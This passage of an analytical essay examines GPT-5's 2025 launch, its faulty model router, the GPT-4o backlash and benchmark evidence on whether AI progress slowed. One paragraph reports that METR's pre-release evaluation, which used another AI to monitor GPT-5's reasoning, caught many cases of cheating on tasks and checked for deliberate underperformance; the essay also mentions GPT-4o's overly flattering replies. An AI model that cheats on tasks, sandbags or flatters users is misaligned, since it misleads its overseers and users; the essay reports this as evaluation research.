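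A broken router could explain some of the mistakes people were sharing. VentureBeat reported that a data scientist, Colin Fraser, had posted screenshots of GPT-5 wrongly answering whether 8.888 repeating equals 9. Another user showed it failing to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, where x is 0.79. A reasoning model, which writes out its working, is less likely to get such questions wrong. But ChatGPT didn't yet show which model had answered, so nobody could tell from a screenshot whether the reasoning model had got the question wrong or had never received it.

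Repairing the fault did not make the router work well. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose laboratory studies such systems, told Goldman that "making it really work is very nontrivial". He compared it to building Amazon's recommendation system, which took years and many specialists. He also suspected, but could not confirm, that the router sometimes split a query between different models and combined answers that didn't quite agree.

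### One name for very good and rather poor models

Mollick's explanation would hold even if nothing had broken down. He noted that GPT-5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index at its high reasoning setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted on 9 August, he wrote that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes "one of the worst", and that which one they got could change within a single conversation. To avoid this, they had to pay to choose a model and know which one to choose.

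He probably compared two settings of the model that OpenAI sold to developers, so the low ranking is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT's fast model. The system card has more direct evidence. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the fast model answered 46% correctly without web search, and GPT-4o answered 44%. OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy also showed a smaller improvement in the fast model than in the reasoning model. A person who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5's fast model got a somewhat better model, but not the leap Altman had described.

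An example with invented numbers shows how much the router could matter. Suppose that 70 of every 100 prompts are easy and 30 are hard. Both GPT-5 models get 95% of the easy prompts right. On the hard ones, the reasoning model gets 80% right and the fast model 40%. If the router sends a share m of the hard prompts to the fast model, the user's average is

0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × (80% − 40% × m) = 90.5% − 12% × m

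| Share of hard prompts sent to the fast model | Hard prompts answered correctly | All prompts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 76% | 89.3% |
| 25% | 70% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 84.5% |
| All | 40% | 78.5% |

Suppose the old fast model got 93% of easy prompts and 35% of hard ones right, and the old reasoning model got 75% of the hard ones right. Someone who used the old fast model for everything got 75.6% right, so GPT-5 is an improvement for them even if the router fails completely. Someone who switched to the old reasoning model for every hard prompt got 87.6% right. That person gains about three points if the router is perfect, gains nothing if it misdirects a quarter of the hard prompts, and loses nine points if it misdirects them all.

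The second kind of user was also more likely to review GPT-5 in public. People testing a new model tend to give it hard questions, and in this example the score on those falls from 80% to 40% as the router gets worse, while the overall average falls much less.

### How few people had used a reasoning model

On 10 August Altman published the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day. It had risen from less than 1% before the launch to 7% after it among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. Willison (2025) pointed out how few people had been using the old menu to move up from GPT-4o.

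These are daily figures, so the share who had ever tried a reasoning model was surely higher. The later ones come from three days after the release, when many people were trying GPT-5 out of curiosity. Still, the difference is large, and it supports Mollick's earlier claim in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that a surprising number of people had never seen what AI could do because they were stuck on GPT-4o and didn't know which of the confusingly named models was better. He expected automatic selection to help most people and thought the results might even shock them.

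But by the same figures, about 93% of free users and 76% of Plus users still didn't use a reasoning model on a given day. Most people usually got GPT-5's fast model, mainly because of how OpenAI had designed the product, and fixing the autoswitcher would not change that.

Axios suggested another reason why people missed the improvement. GPT-5 was strongest in programming, especially in turning an idea into a working website or app. That doesn't produce examples that spread on social media the way pictures from OpenAI's recent image generator had.

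### GPT-4o and the other mistakes

The biggest complaint on Reddit's ChatGPT forum was about the loss of older models, not GPT-5's intelligence. OpenAI had withdrawn those models from ChatGPT as it rolled out GPT-5, and many people were very unhappy to lose GPT-4o (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). According to the launch post, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 for all signed-in users.

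Some users had built work routines around a particular model, and others had become personally attached to one. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life, and that it had "this warmth and understanding that felt... human". Users of o3 also mourned their model, though there were probably far fewer of them.

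Altman agreed on 8 August to let Plus users keep GPT-4o. He later wrote that suddenly withdrawing models that people relied on in their work "was a mistake", and that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology. By 12 August GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users, but free users did not get it back. VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model again.

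OpenAI had intended some of the change that these users disliked. Earlier in 2025 it had reversed an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. It then trained GPT-5 to flatter people less, using scores of how flattering its responses were. In early tests with real users, flattering replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, according to the system card. OpenAI warned in the launch post that reducing flattery can make users less satisfied. Accepting that risk was reasonable, because newspapers had just reported cases in which ChatGPT encouraged people's delusions, as Platformer noted. But users who missed GPT-4o's warmth were unlikely to see the new manner as progress.

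Some of the charts in the launch livestream were wrong. Altman said that people had been working late and were very tired, and that the charts in the written announcement were accurate. The errors didn't affect how good GPT-5 was, but they looked bad in a presentation about a model with PhD-level expertise. Some users also reported that GPT-5 had trouble finding the errors when they showed it the charts.

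Message limits affected the most committed users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025), Plus subscribers could send 100 messages every three hours but could manually select the reasoning model only 200 times a week. Prompts that the router sent to the reasoning model didn't count towards the 200. Subscribers who distrusted the router could therefore overrule it only a small number of times, and they had just lost o3 as well. Within days OpenAI raised the weekly limit to 3,000, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, and subscribers who reached the limit could still use the mini reasoning model.

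### Which complaints outlasted the repairs

OpenAI addressed several of these problems within a week. It had the router working again by 8 August, restored GPT-4o for paying users, and set a new limit high enough that few people would reach it. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT also began to show which model had written an answer when the user hovered over the Regenerate button. Platformer expected the backlash to subside soon. Its columnist had warned on launch day that a model's first day is the worst time to review it, because the reviewer doesn't know enough about it yet.

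On 9 August, a day after Altman said that GPT-5 would seem smarter, The Decoder found users still divided over whether the standard GPT-5 chat model was better than GPT-4o. A faulty router can't easily explain this disagreement, because these users were comparing two fast models. If those who preferred GPT-4o were right, GPT-5's fast model was worse at something they cared about, probably conversation.

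OpenAI treated the complaints as a problem of tone. On 15 August it made GPT-5's default personality warmer, after users had found it "too reserved and professional". It added small acknowledgements such as "Good question", and said its tests showed no increase in flattery. The company was still adjusting its models' personality months later. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had shaped both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 2026).

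The complaints about ability matter more for judging the claim that progress had stalled. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told Goldman that every step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had been massive but that "Four to five was not noticeably better". Goldman published this on 12 August, four days after the repair. The New Yorker article came out the same day, and the Financial Times later asked whether AI was hitting a wall. These writers may well have formed their opinions on the first day, but Newport's history of Orion and Grok 3 would have been the same if the router had worked.

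The best test of this view comes from people who used the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, directly. Developers could do this from the start, without going through the router. OpenAI's own benchmark scores also came from this model, and many of the gains over o3 were small. On SimpleQA it got 55% right, one percentage point more than o3, though it also gave fewer wrong answers. The router can't explain its poor score on ARC-AGI-2 either. Experts who tested the model on practical work also reported mixed results, and some developers complained that Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.1 did better at certain programming tasks from a single prompt.

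Experts who had been using o3 saw only a modest improvement, and a faulty launch can't explain that. It does therefore explain why the verdict was harsher than "modest improvement", along with much of the anger in the first week and some of the silliest mistakes. Mollick's point explains more than Altman's, because most people kept using the weaker model after the breakdown ended.

### Whether the router was there to save money

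OpenAI said it introduced the router because of the model menu, which Altman had called a "very confusing mess" when he briefed the press. A newcomer could not have guessed from the names that GPT-4o and o4-mini were quite different kinds of model, or that o3 was the one to use for a difficult problem.

According to The Decoder, some users suspected that OpenAI was using the router to send costly requests to cheaper models and limit access to reasoning. Platformer argued that people had little reason to trust a company to choose for them, because platforms push people to the cheapest option whenever they can. Aiden Chaoyang He, a co-founder of the AI company TensorOpera, wrote that even OpenAI couldn't train a very large model and had to "resort to" a router, which is close to what Rovatsos had suspected.

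The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge made the most careful case that GPT-5 was a way to cut costs. OpenAI was struggling to serve 700 million people a week, so it had good reason to make each answer cheaper. The newsletter also pointed out that Plus subscribers could send more messages to GPT-5's reasoning model than they could to o3, which OpenAI would probably not have allowed if the new model cost as much to run. That argument depends on the later limit of 3,000 messages, because subscribers' allowance for reasoning fell sharply at first.

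OpenAI's own figures support the claim that GPT-5 was cheaper. The reasoning model did better than o3 across a range of tasks while writing 50% to 80% less text, including its reasoning. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Altman warned of a severe capacity crunch in the week after the launch, and Dataconomy quoted his promise to explain how the company would divide its capacity between ChatGPT and developers, between existing users and new ones, and between research and products.

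The router itself may not have saved money. The share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had grown at least sevenfold, and reasoning costs more than a fast answer. The router could have saved money on subscribers who used to send everything to o3, even questions as simple as how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry". The Algorithmic Bridge defended the router both for cutting this waste and for giving casual users access to reasoning. OpenAI's savings probably came mostly from the cheaper models, and the router used up some of those savings by providing reasoning to people who had never used it before.

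### What became of the router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a single automatic system meant to replace a confusing menu, but six weeks later its paying users arguably had a more complicated one. On 12 August, five days after the launch, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, which used the router, and Fast and Thinking, which bypassed it. Paying users could also turn on a setting that brought back o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1. In September they also got a control for how long the reasoning model should work, with two levels for most subscribers and four for Pro subscribers.

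By that autumn, OpenAI had also begun using the router to send reasoning models the parts of conversations in which someone showed signs of acute distress. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it then trained the fast model, by now called GPT-5 Instant, to handle these parts as well as the reasoning models did, and from 3 October the router sent them to GPT-5 Instant instead.

GPT-5.1, released on 12 November, moved part of the decision about how much to reason into the models themselves. GPT-5.1 Instant could decide to reason a little before answering, GPT-5.1 Thinking adjusted how long it worked, and GPT-5.1 Auto still chose between the two. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, first wondered whether the router was being phased out, then found the new arrangement, if anything, more confusing than the old one.

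When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, it removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu of tools. OpenAI said this was "to maximize choice". It told Wired that these users preferred the standard chat experience, and that the router might return for them once the technology improved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, relaying Wired's report, also cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users. Reasoning models could take minutes to answer, and many people didn't want to wait.

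Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interpreted the change as a way to save money, on the assumption that most free users would never check which model they had. If that is correct, it counts against the suspicion that OpenAI had introduced the router to save money on these users, because removing it could cut costs only if it had been giving them more expensive answers. The removal also undid much of what the launch had achieved for people who, in Mollick's account, had never seen what AI could do. They could still choose reasoning by hand, but hardly any of them had done so before GPT-5.

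The router gradually became less prominent for paying users. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time its reasoning model spent on an answer at the standard and light settings, because users preferred faster responses. In March it reduced the main menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved Auto into a settings panel as an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking".

When GPT-6 reached ordinary chats in October 2026, the release notes listed reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High, plus a separate Pro option. The plan to put everything into one model had not worked out either, since free users got GPT-6 Luna, most paying users got GPT-6 Sol, and the Pro option ran on GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 could start an answer while it was still reasoning and add to it later, which at least made the wait less annoying.

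### The end of GPT-4o

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire the model on 13 February. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure makes the group look smaller than it was, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

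Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users revolted again in the days before the retirement, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI did not give way. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still use it in their own software. OpenAI removed GPT-5's fast and reasoning models from ChatGPT on the same day in February as GPT-4o, which GPT-5 had replaced.

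## The view that the gains had already arrived in earlier releases

Several writers argued that people who already used o3 found GPT-5 only a little better because OpenAI had released most of the improvement since GPT-4 in earlier products, mainly the reasoning models o1 and o3. Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-5 was a relatively small advance because those two models had "already covered a lot of ground".

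Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, argued that people were holding GPT-5 to an unfair standard. They compared it with rival models a few weeks or months old, but in 2023 they had compared GPT-4 with technology that predated the generative AI industry. The forecaster Peter Wildeford (2025) wrote in *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people* that the model was almost exactly in line with existing trends. Both accepted that it was not the leap OpenAI had advertised.

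### How much each release added

Their claim is fairly easy to check, because Epoch AI has run the same two tests on OpenAI's main models since GPT-4. One is GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each, so a model that guesses gets about a quarter right. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes the other, a set of 45 maths problems that students on an olympiad training programme wrote in the style of the AIME, an American contest. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a guess is almost never right.

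Epoch AI publishes the scores on its pages for *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)*, *GPT-4o (May 2024)*, *o1*, *o3* and *GPT-5*. The last column of the table gives the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 59 benchmarks into one scale, set so that GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI re-estimates the index as it adds tests, which can shift a model's score by a few points, so the ECI scores in the table all come from a single estimate.

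| Release | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 36% | 1% | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 49% | 6% | 128.8 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 77% | 73% | 142.7 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 82% | 84% | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 86% | 91% | 150.0 |

On GPQA Diamond the whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 50 percentage points. The step from GPT-4o to o1 supplied 28 of them, or 56%. The same sum for every step gives these shares:

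| Step | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 26% | 6% | 11% |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 56% | 74% | 58% |
| o1 to o3 | 10% | 12% | 18% |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 8% | 8% | 12% |

By all three measures, o1 accounted for more than half of the improvement and GPT-5 for roughly a tenth. The preview version of o1, released in September 2024, scored 135.8 on the index, about halfway between GPT-4o and the finished o1.

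The small shares are the least certain. Epoch AI gives its GPQA scores a standard error of two to three points, so chance could account for much of the four-point gap between o3 and GPT-5. The seven-point gap in maths amounts to about three problems. o1's gains of 28 and 67 points are too large to be due to chance. The starting point makes little difference. GPT-4's June 2023 version scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Jun 2023)*, and starting from there would cut GPT-5's share from 8% to 7%.

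Percentage points also understate the later models' gains, because those models had less room to improve. By September 2026, *GPQA Diamond*, a page by the testing company Vals AI, listed a top score of about 95% and described the benchmark as saturated. One way to correct for this is to compare the odds of a right answer, meaning the share right divided by the share wrong. On the science questions, o1's odds were about 3.5 times GPT-4o's, while o3's and GPT-5's were each about 1.35 times their predecessor's. In maths, the ratios were 42 for o1 and 1.9 for each of the other two. By this measure, GPT-5 improved on its predecessor as much as o3 did, but o1 improved much more than either.

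Like Newport, Wildeford was wary of benchmarks, because they favour tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning helps most. o1 may therefore have helped people with messier work less than the tables suggest. He found that GPT-5's writing got worse when the model reasoned for longer.

### If OpenAI had given the name to o1 or o3

Wildeford had heard rumours that OpenAI considered o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 for the name GPT-5 but judged none of them good enough. He would have given the name to o1, which seemed to him the closest to the qualitative change that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had brought. Lovely preferred o3, because its announcement in December 2024 came with double-digit gains on some of the hardest maths, programming and science tests. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, also thought that o3 should have been GPT-5.

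The index shows what a different choice would have changed:

| Model with the name GPT-5 | Time since GPT-4 | Gain over GPT-4 | Gain over OpenAI's previous model in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 21 months | 16.5 points | 13.9 points |
| o3 | 25 months | 20.9 points | 4.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 29 months | 23.8 points | 2.9 points |

All three gains over GPT-4 work out at between nine and ten points a year, so the choice of which model to call GPT-5 doesn't change the average pace, though it greatly affects how surprising the release was. If o1 had been called GPT-5, it would have improved on the model most people were using by almost five times as much as the actual GPT-5 improved on o3. The model released in August 2025 could then have been called GPT-5.5, and few people would have expected much of it.

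Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the gain between April 2024 and April 2025 was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that anyone who saw a slowdown in GPT-5 was fooling themselves. On the index, about four fifths of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came in those twelve months. Peter Gostev, also quoted by Mowshowitz, was irritated by the complaint that people had waited two years for "an iterative update". When he tried to set up side-by-side comparisons with a 2023 version of GPT-4, he could hardly find an interesting task that it could do. It refused to draw a pelican on a bike in SVG, an image format written as code.

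It is less clear that calling o3 GPT-5 would have given OpenAI a better-received launch. Customers couldn't use o3 until four months after the preview, and Wildeford remembered its release as underwhelming compared with what people had hoped for in December. Hardly any free users used reasoning models before August 2025. A GPT-5 that most ChatGPT users never tried might have disappointed them too, though it would probably have pleased reviewers.

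### A new leader every few weeks

GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year, and Epoch AI has recorded no lead as long since. The second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

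A model released soon after the previous leader is likely to improve on it only slightly. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so seven weeks of progress at that rate is 14 × 7/52, or just under two points. Few users would notice a gain that small. GPT-5 did slightly better, beating the previous leader, OpenAI's own o3-pro, by 2.5 points and the month-old Grok 4 by 3.1. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 only two days earlier.

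GPT-4 had no close rivals at its launch. Google's PaLM 2 came out two months later and still scored 11.5 points lower. Lovely adds that GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's first users were talking to technology about a year old, so upgrading to GPT-4 gave them several years of progress at once. He doubts that any company will deliver such a jump again unless AI can automate AI research, and a company with such AI would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

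A long lead means that nobody has released anything better. GPT-4 led for almost a year, and Claude 3 Opus then overtook it by only 0.3 points, so the best available model hardly improved during a period that many people remember as dizzyingly fast.

Marcus had criticized GPT-5 for being "part of the pack." Competing models perform similarly when they all approach the same limit, but also when their developers copy one another's methods and release often. Distinguishing between these explanations requires checking whether the whole group is still improving.

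### Gains that most people could not see

Lovely's other explanation is that reasoning models had improved quickly in technical subjects such as programming and maths, which made the progress, in his word, "illegible" to most people. The maths scores rose from 1% to 91%, but someone who never gives ChatGPT a contest problem would not have noticed. Someone who used it as an encyclopedia had less improvement to notice, because GPT-4 had already scored 86% in March 2023 on MMLU, an older quiz covering dozens of school and university subjects.

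Popular votes have the same problem. On the website LMArena, people pick the better of two anonymous answers. GPT-5 ranked first, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini. Wildeford gave the result little weight because he thought ordinary voters could no longer tell a good model from a great one, much as most people can't tell a $5 wine from a $500 one.

This helps to explain why the public missed o1 and o3, but not why experts, who could see such gains, were lukewarm about GPT-5. Daniel Litt, a professional mathematician who tests models, found no noticeable improvement in GPT-5's maths, according to Wildeford. His view is much more consistent with the small improvement over o3 shown in the tables than with a large but hidden advance.

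### Fast models and slow ones

Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, pointed out that people who disagree about the pace of AI may be watching different kinds of model. Mowshowitz summarises a talk in which Brundage compared each model with others of similar speed, cost and availability, and argued that each kind keeps improving steadily but at very different rates. Progress looks slowest among the quick, cheap models that answer most people's questions, faster among reasoning models, faster still among the Pro versions, and fastest among expensive models that companies use only internally.

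Epoch AI's figures support most of this. Since September 2024 the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. OpenAI's later releases also fit. In May 2026 ChatGPT's fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, scored 143.6, about the same as o1 had in December 2024, while the slow, expensive GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 161.7. Someone who used only the fast model would have seen roughly what the best models could do almost a year and a half earlier.

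Mowshowitz judged GPT-5's fast model not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality. But he called the reasoning model a substantial upgrade over o3, and Pro a substantial upgrade over o3-pro.

Brundage's argument is weakest for the fastest group. Outsiders can't test models that a company keeps to itself, so they have only the company's word that these are better. Part of the progress among slow models also comes from spending more computing power on each answer, which not everyone can afford. But by Lovely's figures, the price of processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) fell from $37.50 on GPT-4 to $3.44 on GPT-5.

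### The free user and the subscriber

Suppose two people give GPT-5's reasoning model a hard question in August 2025. One has never paid for ChatGPT and has used only GPT-4o. The other pays $20 a month and has been sending every hard question to o3. They get the same model, but they are comparing it with very different earlier ones.

| | Came from GPT-4o | Came from o3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 49% to 86% | 82% to 86% |
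| OTIS Mock AIME | 6% to 91% | 84% to 91% |
| ECI | 21.2 points higher | 2.9 points higher |

On the index, the free user's jump is about seven times as large as the subscriber's. The free user got the gains from o1, o3 and GPT-5 all at once, while the subscriber had already received most of them with o1 and o3. The comparison probably overstates the free user's jump slightly, because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o after the May 2024 version in the table, and the November 2024 version scored about half a point higher.

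Most free users did not reach the reasoning model. Wildeford estimated that about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, since 12 to 14 million of its 700 million users were paying. He also had the impression that free accounts got no extended reasoning, though according to Altman's figures a small minority of free users did get it each day. The rest mostly moved from GPT-4o to a fast model that Mowshowitz thought was little better. The two largest groups of users, free users on the fast model and subscribers who had already used o3, therefore had good reason to find GPT-5 unimpressive.

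### Small steps and slow progress

However, a slowdown would also produce releases that each add less than the one before. In Krietzberg's article, the computer scientists Licato and David Bader said that real improvements were getting harder to achieve. Bader thought GPT-5 was what one should expect from small, cumulative changes, but he also said, "The improvements are slowing down". Lovely conceded that GPT-5 might represent a "relative slowdown", though not stagnation.

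The size of a step can't settle the matter without the time it took. A product that gains two points every two months improves exactly as fast as one that gains twelve points once a year. Dividing each gain on the index by the time between releases gives the following:

| Step | Points gained | Months between releases | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.6 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 13.9 | 7.2 | 23.2 |
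| o1 to o3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 9.5 |

The rate falls twice after o1, which seems to support the critics, but the periods are short and the scores uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5. That uncertainty alone means GPT-5's rate could be anywhere from about 5 points a year, which would be a sharp slowdown, to about 15, which would be no slowdown.

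Progress is easier to judge over longer periods. o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6 points. A rise of 14 points a year from there would have reached about 149 by the day GPT-5 launched, and GPT-5 scored 150. In a separate analysis with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, with the change around April 2024. Releases had become so frequent that each could bring a smaller gain even as progress sped up. However, the acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, so Wildeford's warning about what benchmarks reward applies here too.

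When OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024, some people thought that reinforcement learning might scale up so quickly that AI would progress extremely fast in 2025. Wildeford argued that if they had been right, GPT-5 should have been well ahead of the trend. Instead it was on trend, which he counted as strong evidence against them. He kept his median date for AGI at 2033.

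## How large the step was, and from which model to measure it

Alex Wilkins of New Scientist wrote that on many benchmarks the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI found few tests that could check this by comparing all three models, because most benchmarks on which GPT-3 had a meaningful score were saturated before GPT-5 came out.

### Why two old tests could not show a second leap

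The two benchmarks that Wilkins named to Obsolete were MMLU, the quiz on school and university subjects, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4's gain | Most that GPT-5 could gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 86% | A few points more | 42 points | 14 points |
| HumanEval | 0% | 67% | 93.4% | 67 points | 33 points |

GPT-5 gained less than GPT-4 on both tests, but even perfect scores would have been smaller gains than GPT-4's. These tests would therefore have supported Wilkins whatever OpenAI had released. Earlier models had already scored close to the maximum. According to Epoch AI, o3 scored 93% on MMLU and the small o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval. GPT-5 scored lower than o4-mini on HumanEval, though hardly anyone would conclude that it was worse at programming.

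Counting wrong answers partly avoids this problem. GPT-3 failed every HumanEval problem, and GPT-4 failed a third of them. GPT-5 then made a fifth as many errors as GPT-4, which is the larger improvement. On MMLU, GPT-4 cut the error rate from 56% to 14%, or to a quarter. GPT-5 would have needed to score 96.5% to match that, and "a few more points" probably falls short, which would make GPT-4's improvement the larger one on this test.

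Even steady progress produces smaller and smaller gains on a test with a maximum score. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain why with a simple model in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. Suppose an AI has the same small chance of error, e, at each step of a task, and one error ruins the task. The longest task it can finish half the time then has about 0.69/e steps. The error rates below are invented, and each is half the one before.

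| Chance of error at each step | Success on a 10-step task | Length of task it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 66.5% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 81.7% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 95.1% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 97.5% | 277 steps |

The AI improves by the same factor each time. Its score on the 10-step task rises by 15 points at first and by only 2 at the end, while the length of the tasks it can finish keeps doubling. Real tasks don't follow this pattern exactly, because a model can often notice a mistake and fix it.

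### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI chose benchmarks separately for each step, looking for ones that people in the field cited widely at the time, especially those on which the earlier model struggled. It took the scores from its own testing and filled gaps from release announcements and public leaderboards. The tests for GPT-5 included GPQA Diamond, the mock AIME and MATH Level 5 (a set of hard competition problems). Epoch AI found "dramatic improvements" for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

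This is good evidence that GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4, since a model that had hardly improved would still have done badly on those tests. It is weaker evidence about which step was larger, because there is always room for a large gain if each step is measured with tests on which the older model did badly.

Epoch AI acknowledged that its choice of benchmarks was partly subjective. It also compared raw percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder and more important than going from 50% to 55%.

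Epoch AI also had no results on these tests for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so it used the June 2023 version for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 for the mock AIME. Because it expected these later versions to be better than the original, it treated the resulting gains as a loose lower bound on GPT-5's improvement.

Obsolete compared the models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems, and GPT-5 solved 65%. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5. The gain is very large, but without a comparable score for GPT-3, we can't tell whether it was larger than the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

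### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon comes closest to a single scale for all three models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR calculates it. METR's researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on nearly all of them, over more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

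The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One of the longer tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, which takes about eight hours.

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits this curve to the results:

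chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The paper also reports that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is usually four to six times shorter than its time horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86. With that β and METR's original time horizon for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, the curve gives about 95% success on five-minute tasks, 80% on 27-minute tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks.

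A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, and GPT-5's chance of success varies from one task to another. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

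METR tested GPT-5 before its release as part of a wider assessment of whether the model, or ones soon to follow, might escape human control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how another AI reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating, but it also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing badly on purpose. Because cheating could raise a measured time horizon, METR has people check suspicious attempts and correct the scores where necessary.

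### Counting the doublings

METR's original time horizons were 9 seconds for GPT-3, about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Counting how many times the time horizon doubled makes steps of such different lengths easier to compare. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the later and earlier figures. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the time horizon grew about 33-fold, which is slightly more than five doublings.

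| Step | Time horizon | Growth | Doublings | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 33-fold | 5.1 | 34 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 27-fold | 4.8 | 29 | 6.1 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 1 hour 34 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.5-fold | 0.54 | 3.7 | 6.8 |

By these figures, the step to GPT-5 was slightly smaller than the step to GPT-4 but took five months less, so progress per month was slightly faster. Epoch AI gives the growth as 36-fold for the step to GPT-4 and 25-fold for the step to GPT-5. Its numbers differ from the ones above mainly because of rounding, since METR's unrounded figure for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes.

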